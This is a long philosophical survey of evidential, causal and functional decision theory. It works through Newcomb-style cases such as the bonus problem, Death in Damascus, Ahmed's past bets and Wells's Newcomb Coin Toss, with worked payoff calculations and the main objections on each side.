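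If the chance of having the lesion given each act stays fixed, her deliberation goes like this:

| Probability that she shoots | Probability that she has the lesion | Causal value of shooting |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 20% | 2 |
| 28% | 22.5% | 1 |
| 32% | 25% | 0 |
| 40% | 30% | −2 |

Below about 32%, shooting looks better than refraining, so she becomes more inclined to shoot, and above that it looks worse, so she becomes less inclined. At about 32% the options look equally good, and she has no further reason to change her mind. Joyce concludes that the causal theory, properly applied, makes her indifferent between shooting and refraining.

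Whether she reaches such an equilibrium depends on how she adjusts her beliefs. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, discusses rules that *seek the good*, which raise the probability of an act only if it currently looks better than the agent's overall expectation. In Death in Damascus, an agent who adjusts continuously under such a rule reaches equilibrium. An agent who adjusts in separate steps may swing back and forth between the cities, but she will also reach equilibrium if, for instance, her adjustments shrink over time.

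In Newcomb's problem none of this matters, because two-boxing has the higher causal value whatever the agent believes about the box. Joyce thinks this has misled people into believing that the causal theory forbids an agent to learn anything from her own inclinations. On his account she should learn all she can from them, and then use the resulting beliefs to evaluate every option. He objects that the evidential theory evaluates shooting as if she were certain to shoot and refraining as if certain to refrain, although she can't be certain of both.

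Joyce lists Pearl's paradox among the examples that differ little from Murder Lesion, and says their defining feature is that no act is causally ratifiable. This is true of the reasoning that sends Joe back and forth, since each choice is evidence that the other school would be better. But if his inclination settles which school is better, and he was inclined to A, then B remains the better choice after he has chosen it, so B is ratifiable.

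His reply answers the charge that the causal theory tells Mary to shoot, but it doesn't deliver Egan's verdict that she should definitely refrain. With Wedgwood's numbers, and assuming that all and only psychopaths press, Paul reaches equilibrium when he gives himself a 10% chance of pressing. Pressing and refraining then both have a causal value of 0, so he may do either. If he presses, he will immediately be sure that he is killing himself. Joyce accepts that an agent can rationally choose something she knows she will regret. In Paul's case, that is nearly as hard to believe as the advice Egan attributed to the theory.

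Armendt gives a simpler defense of the causal theory. He thinks shooting was the right recommendation for Mary's initial beliefs, while Joyce thinks it would have been wrong for her to act on those beliefs at all. According to Armendt, Egan applies that recommendation to a later time, when Mary has come to expect a miss and the theory would recommend not shooting.

### Comparing the options within each state

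Other philosophers have changed the theory so that its advice doesn't vary during deliberation. Wedgwood keeps the evidential probabilities but uses them to weigh how an option compares with its alternatives in each state, ignoring how good one state is compared with another. *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* proposes a similar theory, which counts news about whether an act would make things worse but ignores news about how good things already are. Its recommendations don't depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to choose each act.

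With two options, a simple version of this idea is to assume the agent chooses one and calculate its expected advantage over the other. For the risky arm with r = 0.8, this is 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 40 = 40.

| | Advantage of the first option, if chosen | Advantage of the second option, if chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 or arm 2 in the bonus problem, r = 0.8 | −10 | 10 |
| Risky or sure arm, r = 0.8 | 40 | 20 |
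| Risky or sure arm, r = 0.2 | −20 | −40 |
| Pressing or not pressing | −90 | −10 |

An option is ratifiable if its advantage isn't negative. The rule recommends arm 2 in the bonus problem, as the causal theory does, and recommends that Paul not press. It also recommends the risky arm in the sure-payout problem, whatever the agent initially expects to do. But it still does so when r = 0.2, where she can expect only 20 from the risky arm and the other pays a sure 40. This is because she would expect to miss out on 40 by choosing the sure arm, but on only 20 by choosing the risky one. An evidentialist will find this perverse, and an agent who cares about money may well agree.

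### Tossing a coin

If Joe chooses his school by flipping a coin, he has a 50% chance of passing, because the coin breaks the link between his strengths and his school just as random assignment did. That is better than following his inclination but worse than switching once. Pearl points out that randomizing has a different purpose in game theory, where it protects a player from an opponent who is trying to outguess him. Joe has no such opponent, because nature fixed how the exam scores depend on his school.

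Death in Damascus has an opponent of this kind. In the original story, by Gibbard and Harper, Death works from an appointment book that someone compiled weeks earlier from highly reliable predictions. Neither staying in Damascus nor going to Aleppo is ratifiable, since choosing either city is evidence that the appointment is there. But Armendt reports an argument by Harper (1986) that a 50–50 mixture of the two is ratifiable. If the book's predictions can't anticipate how a fair coin will land, an agent who decides to follow the coin has no reason to expect Death in one city more than the other. She therefore has no reason to overrule the coin, and she survives half the time.

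This advice becomes awkward for causal theorists if the coin costs something. Suppose survival is worth 100 and the coin costs 1, so that tossing it is worth 49. Whatever the agent believes about where Death is, at least one city gives her a 50% chance of survival or better. Choosing that city is worth at least 50, so the causal theory never recommends buying the coin. But if the book is right about 99% of those who choose a city themselves, only 1% of them survive. The evidential theory therefore values choosing a city at 1 and recommends buying the coin. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which discusses a counterexample by Ahmed to Joyce's treatment of unstable cases, concludes that the causal theory's hypotheses about how outcomes depend on acts are too limited.

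The uncertainty in which Joyce's deliberation ends is different from tossing an actual coin. An agent who is 32% confident of shooting has not handed the decision to a device that shoots 32% of the time. Frank Arntzenius and David Wallace defended causal decision theory by having deliberation end in a "mixed" decision. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many of these cases their proposal depends on calculating expected utilities incorrectly, and tentatively prefers Joyce's account.

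How much a random device is worth depends on what the predictor can foresee. In the sure-payout problem with the correlation reversed, suppose that the agent's device selects the risky arm with probability m. The technician can foresee m but not how the device will land, and he fills the risky machine with probability 0.8 − 0.6m. This agrees with the earlier figures for players who simply pull one arm. The average payout is then

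m × 100(0.8 − 0.6m) + (1 − m) × 40

The ratifiable mixture is m = 2/3. The machine is then full 40% of the time, so both arms are worth 40 and the agent has no reason to overrule the device. But her average payout is also 40, no more than the sure arm pays. The average is highest at m = 1/3, at about 46.7. That mixture isn't ratifiable, because the machine is full 60% of the time and she would rather pull the risky arm even when the device selects the sure one. To average about 46.7, she has to be able to commit to whatever the device selects.

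If the technician can also foresee how the device will land, he can fill the machine in 20% of the cases where the device will select the risky arm and 80% of the cases where it won't. The average payout becomes 20m + 40(1 − m), so any randomizing makes her worse off than taking the sure 40. A predictor can also punish randomizing directly. Armendt mentions a version of Death in Damascus from Weirich (1985) in which Death notices if the man leaves his choice to chance. Death then abandons the appointment book and comes to find him wherever he is.

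## The objection that the payout is already settled

By the time the agent in the bonus problem pulls an arm, the technician has gone home. Either both machines hold the jackpot of 100 or neither does, and arm 2 pays an extra 10 in either case. Causal theorists conclude that she should pull arm 2, although 80% of those who pull arm 1 get the jackpot and only 20% of those who pull arm 2 do. Their *dominance argument* has four premises:

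1. The technician read her predisposition and set the jackpot before she chose.
2. Her choice has no influence on her predisposition or the jackpot.
3. Arm 2 pays 10 more than arm 1 if the jackpot is there, and 10 more if it isn't.
4. If one option pays more than another in every state, and the choice has no influence on the state, a rational agent prefers the option that pays more.

Therefore, she should pull arm 2.

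The description of the problem seems to guarantee the first three premises. Evidentialists usually reject the fourth, because they trust dominance only when the states are also probabilistically independent of the options. The causal argument does not depend on the reliability, and would be the same if nobody who pulled arm 2 ever got the jackpot.

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, quotes Lewis on how the two sides reason differently. One-boxers rely on indicative conditionals, such as "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", while two-boxers rely on counterfactual ones, such as that an agent would be a thousand poorer if she took only one box than if she took both. Both kinds of conditional can be true of the same agent. If she pulls arm 1, she will probably get the jackpot, and if she had pulled arm 2, she would have got 10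 more. So the two sides can agree on all the facts about the machines and still disagree about which conditional should guide her.

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, sets out a related argument that goes back to Nozick. If the agent could look inside the machines, she would pull arm 2 whatever she saw. She already knows this, so she should do now what she would do if she were better informed. Evidentialists agree that she would pull arm 2 after looking, but she hasn't looked, so her choice is still evidence about the payout.

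This answer commits the evidentialist to some odd behaviour. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will show the agent what is in the opaque box unless she pays them $1. An evidentialist pays, because she knows that she would take both boxes after seeing the contents, and that the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. If she doesn't look, she will take only the opaque box and probably find $1 million in it.

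### Managing the news

Lewis objected that the evidential theory "commends the ostrich as rational" because it recommends acts for the news they bring. On Lewis's view, an agent who pulls arm 1 gives up 10 to get good news, though she could reply, as Ahmed does, that she wants the jackpot itself.

Isaacs and Levinstein think that Lewis was right but that Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it, because other theories recommend one-boxing without giving weight to news. One of them, *cohesive decision theory*, tells an agent to do whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do at the start of her life, before anyone made a prediction. They also consider the dollar paid for ignorance a weak case against the evidential theory, because the agent pays it to prevent a later choice that she now disapproves of, and that can be sensible.

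They offer a new case, Torture, in which paying brings no benefit. John's captors have tossed a fair coin in private. They will torture him if it landed tails and release him unharmed if it landed heads. First he spends two rounds in a cell watching a light. In each round it flashes red with probability 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if heads, and otherwise it flashes green. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later round shows red too. The captors then erase his memory, so he can't tell which round he is in, but he is certain he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

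Paying has no effect on the coin, but it does change how often captives see red. Take 200 captives, for 100 of whom the coin landed tails. On average:

| | Red lights, tails group | Red lights, heads group | Tails group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| Everybody pays | 189 | 29 | 86.7% |

In each group, nine captives would have seen a red light and then a green one, but rigging the device turns their green light red. A red light is therefore slightly weaker evidence of torture for a captive who pays. Under the evidential theory, John should pay if avoiding torture is worth more than about $60 to him, even though the captors torture the same 100 people in both rows. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a migraine-warning service to send false alarms as well as real ones, so that each warning is less worrying.

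The tickle defence can't help here, since the relevant evidence is what John does. But the calculation does depend on how he should reason when he doesn't know which round it is. Some philosophers hold that when John sees red, he should conclude only that he sees red at least once. On that view, the probability of torture is about 84% whether he pays or not, so an evidentialist keeps her dollar. To avoid this dispute, Isaacs and Levinstein add another coin toss that makes the light bright in one round and dim in the other. John then never has the same experience twice, and they argue that all the major views give 90% and 86.7%. They concede that requiring choices to be ratifiable would plausibly change the verdict, but they reject that requirement for the same reason Wedgwood does.

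An evidentialist could say that John should have settled on a policy before he saw any light. At that point, the probability of torture was 50% under either policy, so he had no reason to pay. Choosing a policy in advance saves him the dollar, but it departs from the theory that tells him to act on the evidence he has now, and Torture is a serious problem for that theory.

It is less clear that the bonus problem has the same fault. Captives who pay are tortured as often as captives who don't, but agents who pull arm 1 collect the jackpot more often than agents who pull arm 2. Whether that is a reason to pull arm 1 is a separate dispute, but an evidentialist who pulls it is not just making bad news more common.

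### Selection mistaken for effect

A doctor looks up the hospital records for HAART (highly active antiretroviral therapy), a combination of drugs against HIV. She finds that patients who received it died more often than patients who didn't. The reason is that doctors gave it mostly to patients who were already very ill. With invented figures for 1,000 patients:

| | Very ill | Less ill | Death rate overall |
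|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 180 of 450 died | 2 of 50 died | 36.4% |
| Untreated | 30 of 50 died | 45 of 450 died | 15% |

The treatment lowers the death rate from 60% to 40% among the very ill and from 10% to 4% among the rest. In a randomized trial, 22% of treated patients and 35% of untreated patients would die. Critics object that the evidential theory relies on the probability of death given treatment, so it implies that the doctor should withhold drugs that save lives. They add that an evidentialist who corrects for how ill the patients were has given up her theory.

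That last step is unfair because an evidentialist should use the probability of death given the treatment and everything else she knows. If she knows her patient is very ill, she compares 40% with 60%. If she has no information about how ill he is, her decision doesn't indicate it either, because she isn't choosing as the doctors in the records did, so she compares 22% with 35%. She uses causal knowledge to find the right probabilities, but she still applies the evidential formula to them.

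Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, calls this approach sophisticated evidential decision theory. The agent in effect conditions on confounders, and Vassend counts the tickle defence as one way of doing so. But he warns that the two theories no longer differ if their supporters may justify their probabilities in any way they like.

The difference remains when a confounder influences the agent without her noticing. Suppose the doctor unknowingly responds to a patient's pallor. As a result, 70% of the patients she treats are very ill, compared with 30% of those she doesn't treat. She knows these figures but not what produces them, and calculates a death rate of 29.2% with treatment and 25% without. According to the evidential theory, she should then withhold a treatment that would improve every patient's chances.

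An evidentialist can reply that a doctor who has worked all this out has stopped going by hunches, so the figures no longer apply to her. This is plausible for pallor, but the reply isn't available in the bonus problem, where the reliability of 0.8 is supposed to hold for agents who have gone through exactly this reasoning. An evidentialist in that problem knows that the correlation between arm 1 and the jackpot comes from selection, not from any effect of the arm, and still lets it guide her choice.

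### Holding the jackpot fixed

*Egan and Agents* argues that evidentialists should object to this by their own standards, and offers a test. The test concerns a feature that matters to the agent, correlates with her options, and doesn't depend causally on what she does. One checks whether the evidential comparison misleads her, first assuming that the feature is present and then assuming that it is absent.

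In the bonus problem the feature is the jackpot. If the jackpot is there, arm 2 would pay 110, but its evidential expected utility is 30. If the jackpot isn't there, arm 1 would pay nothing, but its evidential expected utility is 80. The agent doesn't know which case she is in, but she knows that in either case one arm's expected utility is far from what it would pay. She also knows that arm 1 has the higher expected utility only because the calculation gives the jackpot different probabilities for the two arms, when in fact it is there for both or for neither.

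Ordinary evidence is usually reliable because of a causal link. A sore throat can wrongly suggest a cold, but it usually doesn't, because colds usually cause sore throats. An agent choosing between two arms needs an estimate of the payout for each, including the one she won't pull, but the causal link between her predisposition and her choice supports only the estimate for the arm she does pull.

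The paper's remedy keeps the evidential formula but replaces the conditional probabilities with "fictive" ones that are the same for every option, by default the average of the real ones. Its main example is a man whose pre-migraine state makes him want chocolate. The state has a probability of 0.9 if he eats chocolate and 0.2 if he doesn't. A migraine is worth −100 and chocolate 1, so eating has an evidential value of −89 and abstaining −20. With a fictive probability of 0.55 for both options, the values are −54 and −55, so eating is better. In the bonus problem, the fictive probability is 0.5 and arm 2 has the higher value, 60 against 50. The remedy also implies that Egan's Paul should not press his button.

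An evidentialist needn't agree that she misjudges anything. Her value of 30 for arm 2 correctly states what agents who pull arm 2 collect on average. It doesn't imply that the jackpot would disappear if she pulled that arm. The critic thinks the value should estimate what *this* agent would collect from arm 2, even if she is going to pull arm 1. That is a reasonable demand, but it is the causal theorist's, so the test gives an evidentialist little reason to change her mind unless she already finds the dominance argument attractive.

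The remedy is also less definite when neither option dominates. In the sure-payout problem, the average is 0.5, which favours the risky arm, although the agent's actual probability of being predisposed to that arm was 0.3. Under the paper's proposal, she may also weight the two probabilities unequally if one kind of error would be worse than the other. If the weighted average falls below 0.4, she should pull the sure arm.

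According to *Egan and Agents*, Price defended the evidential theory in 1991 without any fictive probabilities. He argued that someone who abstains from chocolate to avoid the news of a migraine differs from people who abstain because they don't want any, so their records give him no evidence about himself. *Egan and Agents* replies that the first abstainer must still guess the missing probability, and that the same argument would let Paul ignore the danger that he is a psychopath.

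### Betting against the past

Ahmed constructed cases in which the dominance argument leads to a certain loss. In one, which Kment calls Past-Bet, an agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature together determine everything she does. Let P be the proposition that they determine she will keep her arm down. She can keep it down or raise it, and each act counts as a bet on P.

| | P is true | P is false |
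|---|---|---|
| Keeps her arm down | $1 | −$10 |
| Raises her arm | $10 | −$1 |

Raising her arm pays $9 more in both columns, and she has no influence on the past or the laws, so by Premise 4 she should raise it. But she can work out beforehand that if she raises it, P is false and she loses $1, and that if she keeps it down, P is true and she wins $1. The evidential theory recommends keeping her arm down, and Kment agrees with Ahmed that she should.

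This is a version of the bonus problem in which the jackpot is $11, the bonus is $9 and the reliability is 1, with $10 deducted from every payout. A causal theorist therefore has to either accept the bet or explain why dominance reasoning is sound at the machines but not here.

In another of Ahmed's cases, the agent is confident that a deterministic principle L is a law of nature. She can assert or deny L and wants only to tell the truth, so she should surely assert it. Suppose she does, and L is true. If she had denied L instead, with the same past, events would have departed from L, so L would have been false and her denial true. By this reasoning, denying L would have been truthful whenever asserting it would have been, so the causal theory values the denial at least as highly as the assertion.

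Both verdicts depend on Lewis's assumption that if she had acted differently, the past would have been nearly the same and a small "miracle" would have broken the actual laws. One could instead assume that the laws would have held and the past would have been different. The causal theory then gives the right answer in both cases, but Kment describes a similar bet where it gives the wrong one under this assumption.

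Joyce defends the causal theory's advice in a variant of Past-Bet where the agent is confident but not certain of determinism. He argues that if determinism is true, only one act is open to her and she isn't really choosing, so she should consider only what happens if it is false. Kment replies with another bet. Betting on determinism wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, even someone nearly sure of determinism should bet against it. This seems a decisive objection to ignoring the deterministic possibilities altogether.

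A more promising response is that two cells in the table for Past-Bet describe impossible outcomes. Nobody can raise her arm when the past and the laws of nature determine that she won't. Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson propose that an agent should disregard any outcome that, given the act, would certainly violate the actual laws. An agent who considers raising her arm then disregards the $10, so she keeps her arm down.

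Kment's counterexample adds a coin tossed yesterday, with a 60% chance of tails. The agent wins $1 by raising her arm if P is true or the coin landed heads, and by keeping it down if P is true and the coin landed tails. If she raises it, P is false, so she wins only if the coin landed heads, a 40% chance. If she keeps it down, P is true, so she wins if the coin landed tails, a 60% chance. But each act is compatible with both winning and losing, so the proposal disregards nothing and still recommends raising her arm.

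Ahmed's cases are good evidence that premise 4 is too strong, but they don't show that it fails in the bonus problem, where all four cells are possible and 20% of those who pull arm 2 receive 110. A causal theorist could limit the premise to cases where every option is compatible with every state. She would then need another explanation of the bet with the coin, but her advice about the bonus problem would be the same.

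### Kment's combination of the two theories

Kment's own theory is meant to give the right answer both in Ahmed's cases and in at least some versions of Newcomb's problem. The agent should hold fixed all the facts that her decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws, and evaluate each option on the assumption that these facts leave it possible. If she is certain that these facts determine her act, raising her arm is possible only in situations where she raises it, so the theory gives the evidential answer. If she is certain that they don't, every option is possible in every situation, so the theory gives the causal answer.

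An agent who is unsure takes a weighted average. In the notation used for evidential and causal expected utility, the value of arm a is

w · V(a) + (1 − w) · U(a)

where V(a) assumes that the unaffected facts determine her choice, U(a) assumes that they don't, and w is the probability that they do, given that they leave a possible.

To apply this to the bonus problem, suppose that the two predispositions are equally likely beforehand, that r is 0.8 and that she is equally likely to pull either arm, whether or not the unaffected facts determine what she does. Let d be her initial probability that they do. If they do, a given arm is possible only half the time, and otherwise it is always possible. So

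w = (d/2) / (d/2 + 1 − d) = d/(2 − d)

| Probability that her choice is determined | Value of arm 1 | Value of arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 60 |
| 29% | 55 | 55 |
| 50% | 60 | 50 |
| 100% | 80 | 30 |

An agent who gives determinism a probability of more than about 29% should pull arm 1. In Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time and the same symmetrical assumptions, the threshold is about 0.2%. Almost anyone who isn't quite sure that we have indeterministic free will would therefore have to take one box, so a causal theorist would find this a poor compromise.

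Kment has to reject premise 4 as well. His replacement adds the condition that each state has the same probability whichever of the two options the agent assumes to be possible. The bonus problem meets this condition if the agent is certain that nothing determines her choice, but not if she is certain that something does.

The theory also produces a sudden jump. Suppose an agent is certain that the unaffected facts give one of the arms a 99% chance of being pulled, then 99.9%, then 99.99%. The values of the two arms stay at 50 and 60. When she becomes certain that those facts determine her choice, the values change to 80 and 30. Kment replies that the jump is unsurprising, because her probabilities for the jackpot, given that each arm is possible, jump at the same point. This explains the source of the jump, but it doesn't make it much easier to believe that the last hundredth of a percentage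 point should matter so much when the technician's success rate has stayed the same.

Kment's theory also does not distinguish cases involving a predictor from cases involving a parasite. On Kment's theory, as on evidential theory, a convinced determinist who can find no fact to screen off her choice should leave the kitten alone. The theory therefore seems more attractive for the bets it was designed for than for ordinary hidden traits.

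### Causation and crystal balls

Price rejects premise 2 instead, at least for some predictors. His argument starts from Lewis's view that an agent's degrees of belief should normally match the objective chances as she understands them. Lewis made an exception for "inadmissible" evidence, such as a reliable crystal ball that reveals how a chance process will turn out. An agent with such a ball should believe what it shows, whatever the chances are.

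Suppose the crystal ball reveals that a fair coin will land tails if she bets on heads. If the ball's evidence overrides the chances, she should expect to lose, so she should decline the bet. If she goes by what her bet can cause, the coin still has a 50% chance of landing heads, and she should accept the bet at good enough odds. Price argues that Lewis's advice about inadmissible evidence conflicts with his causal decision theory in some cases of this kind.

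Price's solution ties causation to the conditional probabilities that a rational agent uses when she deliberates. If it is rational for her to treat taking one box as evidence of the million, then the million depends causally on her choice in the relevant sense, however strange that is. He recommends one-boxing in the most "supernatural" versions of Newcomb's problem and agrees with causal theorists about more realistic ones. A case in which a technician merely studies players' habits would presumably count as realistic, so arm 2 would be the right choice.

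Price expects people to call this a verbal trick, and the complaint has some force. A causal theorist can accept his use of the word "causation" and still ask whether anything the agent does now would change what is already in the box. If it wouldn't, the theorist still has her reason for taking both boxes.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares developed *functional decision theory*, in which the agent can also influence a past prediction, but they don't call this influence causal. The agent asks what would happen if her *decision procedure* had a different output. The procedure is abstract, like a computer program, and can run in more than one place. If the predictor worked out what her procedure would choose, a different output would have meant a different prediction.

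Isaacs and Levinstein describe functional decision theory as very close to causal decision theory in form. Both theories hold fixed whatever the agent can't influence and ignore any evidence her choice provides about it. They differ over what she influences, since on the functional theory she controls the output of her decision procedure and therefore the prediction. In Torture, the coin doesn't depend on John's decision procedure, so under both theories he should keep his dollar.

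So in the bonus problem, the agent needs to know both that the technician's reliability is 0.8 and how the technician achieved it.

| How the technician sets the jackpot | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| He works through the agent's reasoning | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 1 |
| He tests for a gene that accompanies a preference for arm 1 | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 2 |

In the second row, the gene would be the same whichever choice her procedure produced, so the functional theorist takes the bonus. Yudkowsky and Soares's smoker smokes for the same reason. This distinction matches a common intuition that agents should treat predictors and parasites differently. Neither of the older theories can easily explain that intuition from the probabilities and the order of events alone.

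The technician might use both methods. Suppose that he works through the agent's reasoning with probability q, always correctly, and otherwise tests for the gene, which half of all agents have. The functional values are then

arm 1: q × 100 + (1 − q) × 50 = 50 + 50q

arm 2: q × 10 + (1 − q) × 60 = 60 − 50q

so she should pull arm 1 if q is more than 0.1. The evidential threshold was also a difference of 0.1 in the probability of the jackpot, but the evidentialist counts the whole difference, including any part that comes from the gene. The functional theorist counts only the part that comes from the technician's tracking her reasoning.

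Causal theorists will object that it makes no sense to suppose that her procedure outputs something different today and thereby changes what the technician did yesterday. The theory also needs an account of when two processes count as the same procedure. Isaacs and Levinstein note that the predictor needn't run the agent's procedure, as long as the procedure's output somehow influences the prediction. This makes many ordinary predictors hard to classify. Suppose the technician has only noticed that players with her background usually pull arm 1. His forecast may depend on a procedure they all share if those players reason as she does, but not if they pull it out of habit. Good records of the machines are enough to calculate V, but they don't settle which arm the functional theory recommends.

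## Do higher average winnings justify the evidential choice?

Agents who pull arm 1 in the bonus problem collect 80 on average, and agents who pull arm 2 collect 30. Lewis reported in 1981 that one-boxers taunted two-boxers about this kind of gap with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", which has since become the name of an argument.

Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, warns against one way of putting it. Suppose an evidentialist argues that arm 1 has the higher expected return and that rational agents maximize expected return. "Expected return" here is just evidential expected utility, so a causal theorist will reject the second premise. Wells therefore restates the argument as an inference to the best explanation. For the bonus problem, it goes:

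1. Agents who follow evidential decision theory end up richer, on average, than agents who follow causal decision theory.
2. The best explanation is that the evidential theory gives rational advice in this problem and the causal theory gives irrational advice.
3. Therefore, the evidential theory gives rational advice in this problem and the causal theory doesn't.

The first premise follows from the technician's reliability of 0.8, so the dispute is about the second.

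### Winnings and opportunities

A causal theorist has another explanation, which is that the two groups faced different machines.

| | Agents who pull arm 1 | Agents who pull arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jackpot is there | 80% | 20% |
| Average payout | 80 | 30 |
| Average payout if they had pulled the other arm | 90 | 20 |

Everyone who pulled arm 1 won 10 less than they could have, while those who pulled arm 2 won the full amount available to them. On this view, the arm 2 group is poorer because it had less to win.

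Wells supports the reply with a case he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but a reliable observer fills the opaque one if he judges that the agent has blue eyes. Blue-eyed Blue takes one box every month and nearly always gets $1,000,000. Green-eyed Green takes both and nearly always gets $1,000. Blue is much richer, but she would have been even richer if she had taken both boxes, and Green couldn't have done any better. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box, then a theory that recommends one-boxing in Bluecomb has richer followers than a theory that recommends two-boxing, but nobody would count that in its favour. Wells thinks Newcomb's predictor may be using brain scans the way this observer uses eye colour.

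Evidential decision theory recommends two-boxing in Bluecomb, as Wells notes, because an agent who knows her own eye colour learns nothing more about it from her choice. This suggests that the argument should compare only agents who have the same evidence. Among people who know that their eyes are green, those who take both boxes are richer. Among people who know only what the agent in the bonus problem knows, those who pull arm 1 are richer. So Bluecomb is a counterexample to comparing average winnings across agents with different evidence, but not to the restricted comparison. A causal theorist can still object that agents with the same evidence may have had unequal opportunities without knowing it.

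*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* (Ahmed, 2019) challenges the claim that two-boxers lacked the opportunity to get rich. It starts from examples that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969 for the debate about free will. In these examples, Black wants Jones to act in a certain way and will intervene at the first sign that Jones is about to do something else. Jones, of his own accord, does what Black wants, so Black never intervenes. Frankfurt's followers typically hold that Jones still had no opportunity to act otherwise.

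In Ahmed's version, Jones chooses between two buttons. Button O pays $1,000 and button M pays nothing, but Black wants everybody who presses M to get $1,000,000. A chip in Jones's brain detects a neural pattern that always comes before a decision to press M, though it can also occur without one. If the chip detects the pattern, Black resets the machine so that both buttons pay an extra million. The pattern doesn't occur, and Jones presses O and gets $1,000. According to Ahmed, Jones had an opportunity to press M. If Black's readiness to intervene removes opportunities, Jones had no opportunity to press M *without* getting the million, so he had an opportunity to get the million.

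As Ahmed says, the conclusion is conditional. A causal theorist can answer that Black's plan removed no opportunity, because pressing M on the machine as it stood would have paid nothing. She then has to say something similar about Frankfurt's original examples, but this will bother her only if she found those examples convincing.

### When average winnings are good evidence

Winnings can still matter in some cases under the opportunity reply. In a case Wells calls Coin Toss, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. An agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. People who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, and people who pay lose $2,000 on average. Both groups get the same mixture of boxes, so the difference in winnings is a good sign that paying is a mistake.

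Going against one's inclination in the Greedy Casino passes this test too. The 45% win rate for switching and the 15% for staying apply to the same gambler facing the same two machines. As long as the decision to switch doesn't depend on drunkenness or the lights, gamblers who switch and gamblers who stay have equally good machines available, and those who stay choose the worse one. In the bonus problem, by contrast, the better arm was worth 90 on average to agents who pulled arm 1 and only 30 to agents who pulled arm 2.

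Causal theorists would like a case of this sort in which the evidentialist does worse. Lewis looked for one and decided there was none. In 2008 Frank Arntzenius proposed one about betting on baseball. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of games. Before each game, an agent must either risk $2 to win $1 on the Yankees or risk $1 to win $2 on the Red Sox, and a perfect predictor first tells her whether she will win her bet. Whichever she is told, the Red Sox bet looks better to her, because she would rather win $2 than $1 and rather lose $1 than $2. An evidentialist therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game, while someone who always bets on the Yankees gains an average of 70 cents.

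Wells agrees with critics of this example that it mixes two points of view. Among people told they will win, those who bet on the Red Sox do better, and the same is true among people told they will lose. Before the announcement, betting on the Yankees looks better, but the evidential theory also recommends that bet at that point. A causal theorist can't count on the 70 cents either, because if she is sure she will bet on the Yankees and then hears that she will lose, she should conclude that the Yankees will lose and change her bet.

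### Newcomb Coin Toss

Wells's own example, Newcomb Coin Toss, begins with the box from Coin Toss. Once the coin has settled what is in it, a predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy the box for $3,000 or take it for free. He then sets a light:

| | He predicts that she takes it for free | He predicts that she buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | On | On or off, by coin toss |
| Bill in the box | On or off, by coin toss | Off |

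The agent can look at the light for free before she decides about the box, but she must pay $2,000 to decide without looking.

Without the light, her choice tells her nothing about the contents. The cheque has a probability of one half either way, so both theories give the same values:

take for free: 0.5 × 6,000 − 0.5 × 4,000 = 1,000

buy: 0.5 × 3,000 − 0.5 × 7,000 = −2,000

The light makes her choice informative because it depends on both the contents and the prediction. Suppose that the predictor is never wrong and the light is on. If she buys the box, he must have predicted it, and he would have turned the light off if the box had held the bill. The box therefore holds the cheque. If she takes it for free, the light was certain to be on with the cheque inside and had a 50% chance of being on with the bill, so the probability of the cheque is 2/3. When the light is off, the corresponding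 probabilities are 1/3 and 0. Her evidential values are:

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the box | 3,000 | −3,667 |
| Takes it for free | 2,667 | −4,000 |

An evidentialist who looks will therefore buy the box, whatever she sees. Before she sees the light, buying looks $3,000 worse, so she hopes she won't do it, but she can foresee that she will. She therefore pays the fee, because paying it and then taking the box for free is worth $1,000 − $2,000 = −$1,000, while looking and then buying is worth −$2,000.

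A causal theorist saves $3,000 by taking the box for free, whatever the light shows, so she has no reason to avoid looking. She gains $1,000 on average while the evidentialist loses $1,000. Both had the same chance of finding a cheque, because the coin toss came before the prediction and didn't depend on it. Wells concludes that the evidentialist is poorer because she chooses irrationally.

Wells's appendix shows that the example still works if the predictor is right 99% of the time. The cheque is worth $10,000 more than the bill and buying costs $3,000, so an evidentialist who sees the light buys only if buying raises the probability of the cheque by more than 0.3. The increase is 0.33 with a perfect predictor and 0.32 with a 99% reliable one. Below about 97%, she takes the box for free and has no reason to pay the fee, so the example fails. It therefore works over a much narrower range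 of reliability than Newcomb's problem, though Wells needs only one good example.

### Did the two agents have the same chance?

The evidentialist might blame her loss on being unable to commit herself. If she could give a proxy written instructions to skip the fee and take the box for free, she would do so and earn as much as the causal theorist. Wells replies that the causal theorist can't commit herself either and still ends up $2,000 ahead, so this inability doesn't explain the difference.

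In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed replies that Wells has not presented a decision problem in which evidentialists do worse despite equal opportunities. He argues that Wells's example can yield four different decision problems and that evidentialists do at least as well in each. He also claims to have another case in which causal theorists have the same opportunities as evidentialists but end up poorer.

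*Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) explains the complaint about fairness. When deciding whether to pay the fee, the evidentialist and the causal theorist each expect to use their own theory later, so they have different evidence about what will happen if they look. Even a causal theorist would pay if she expected to become an evidentialist before the second stage.

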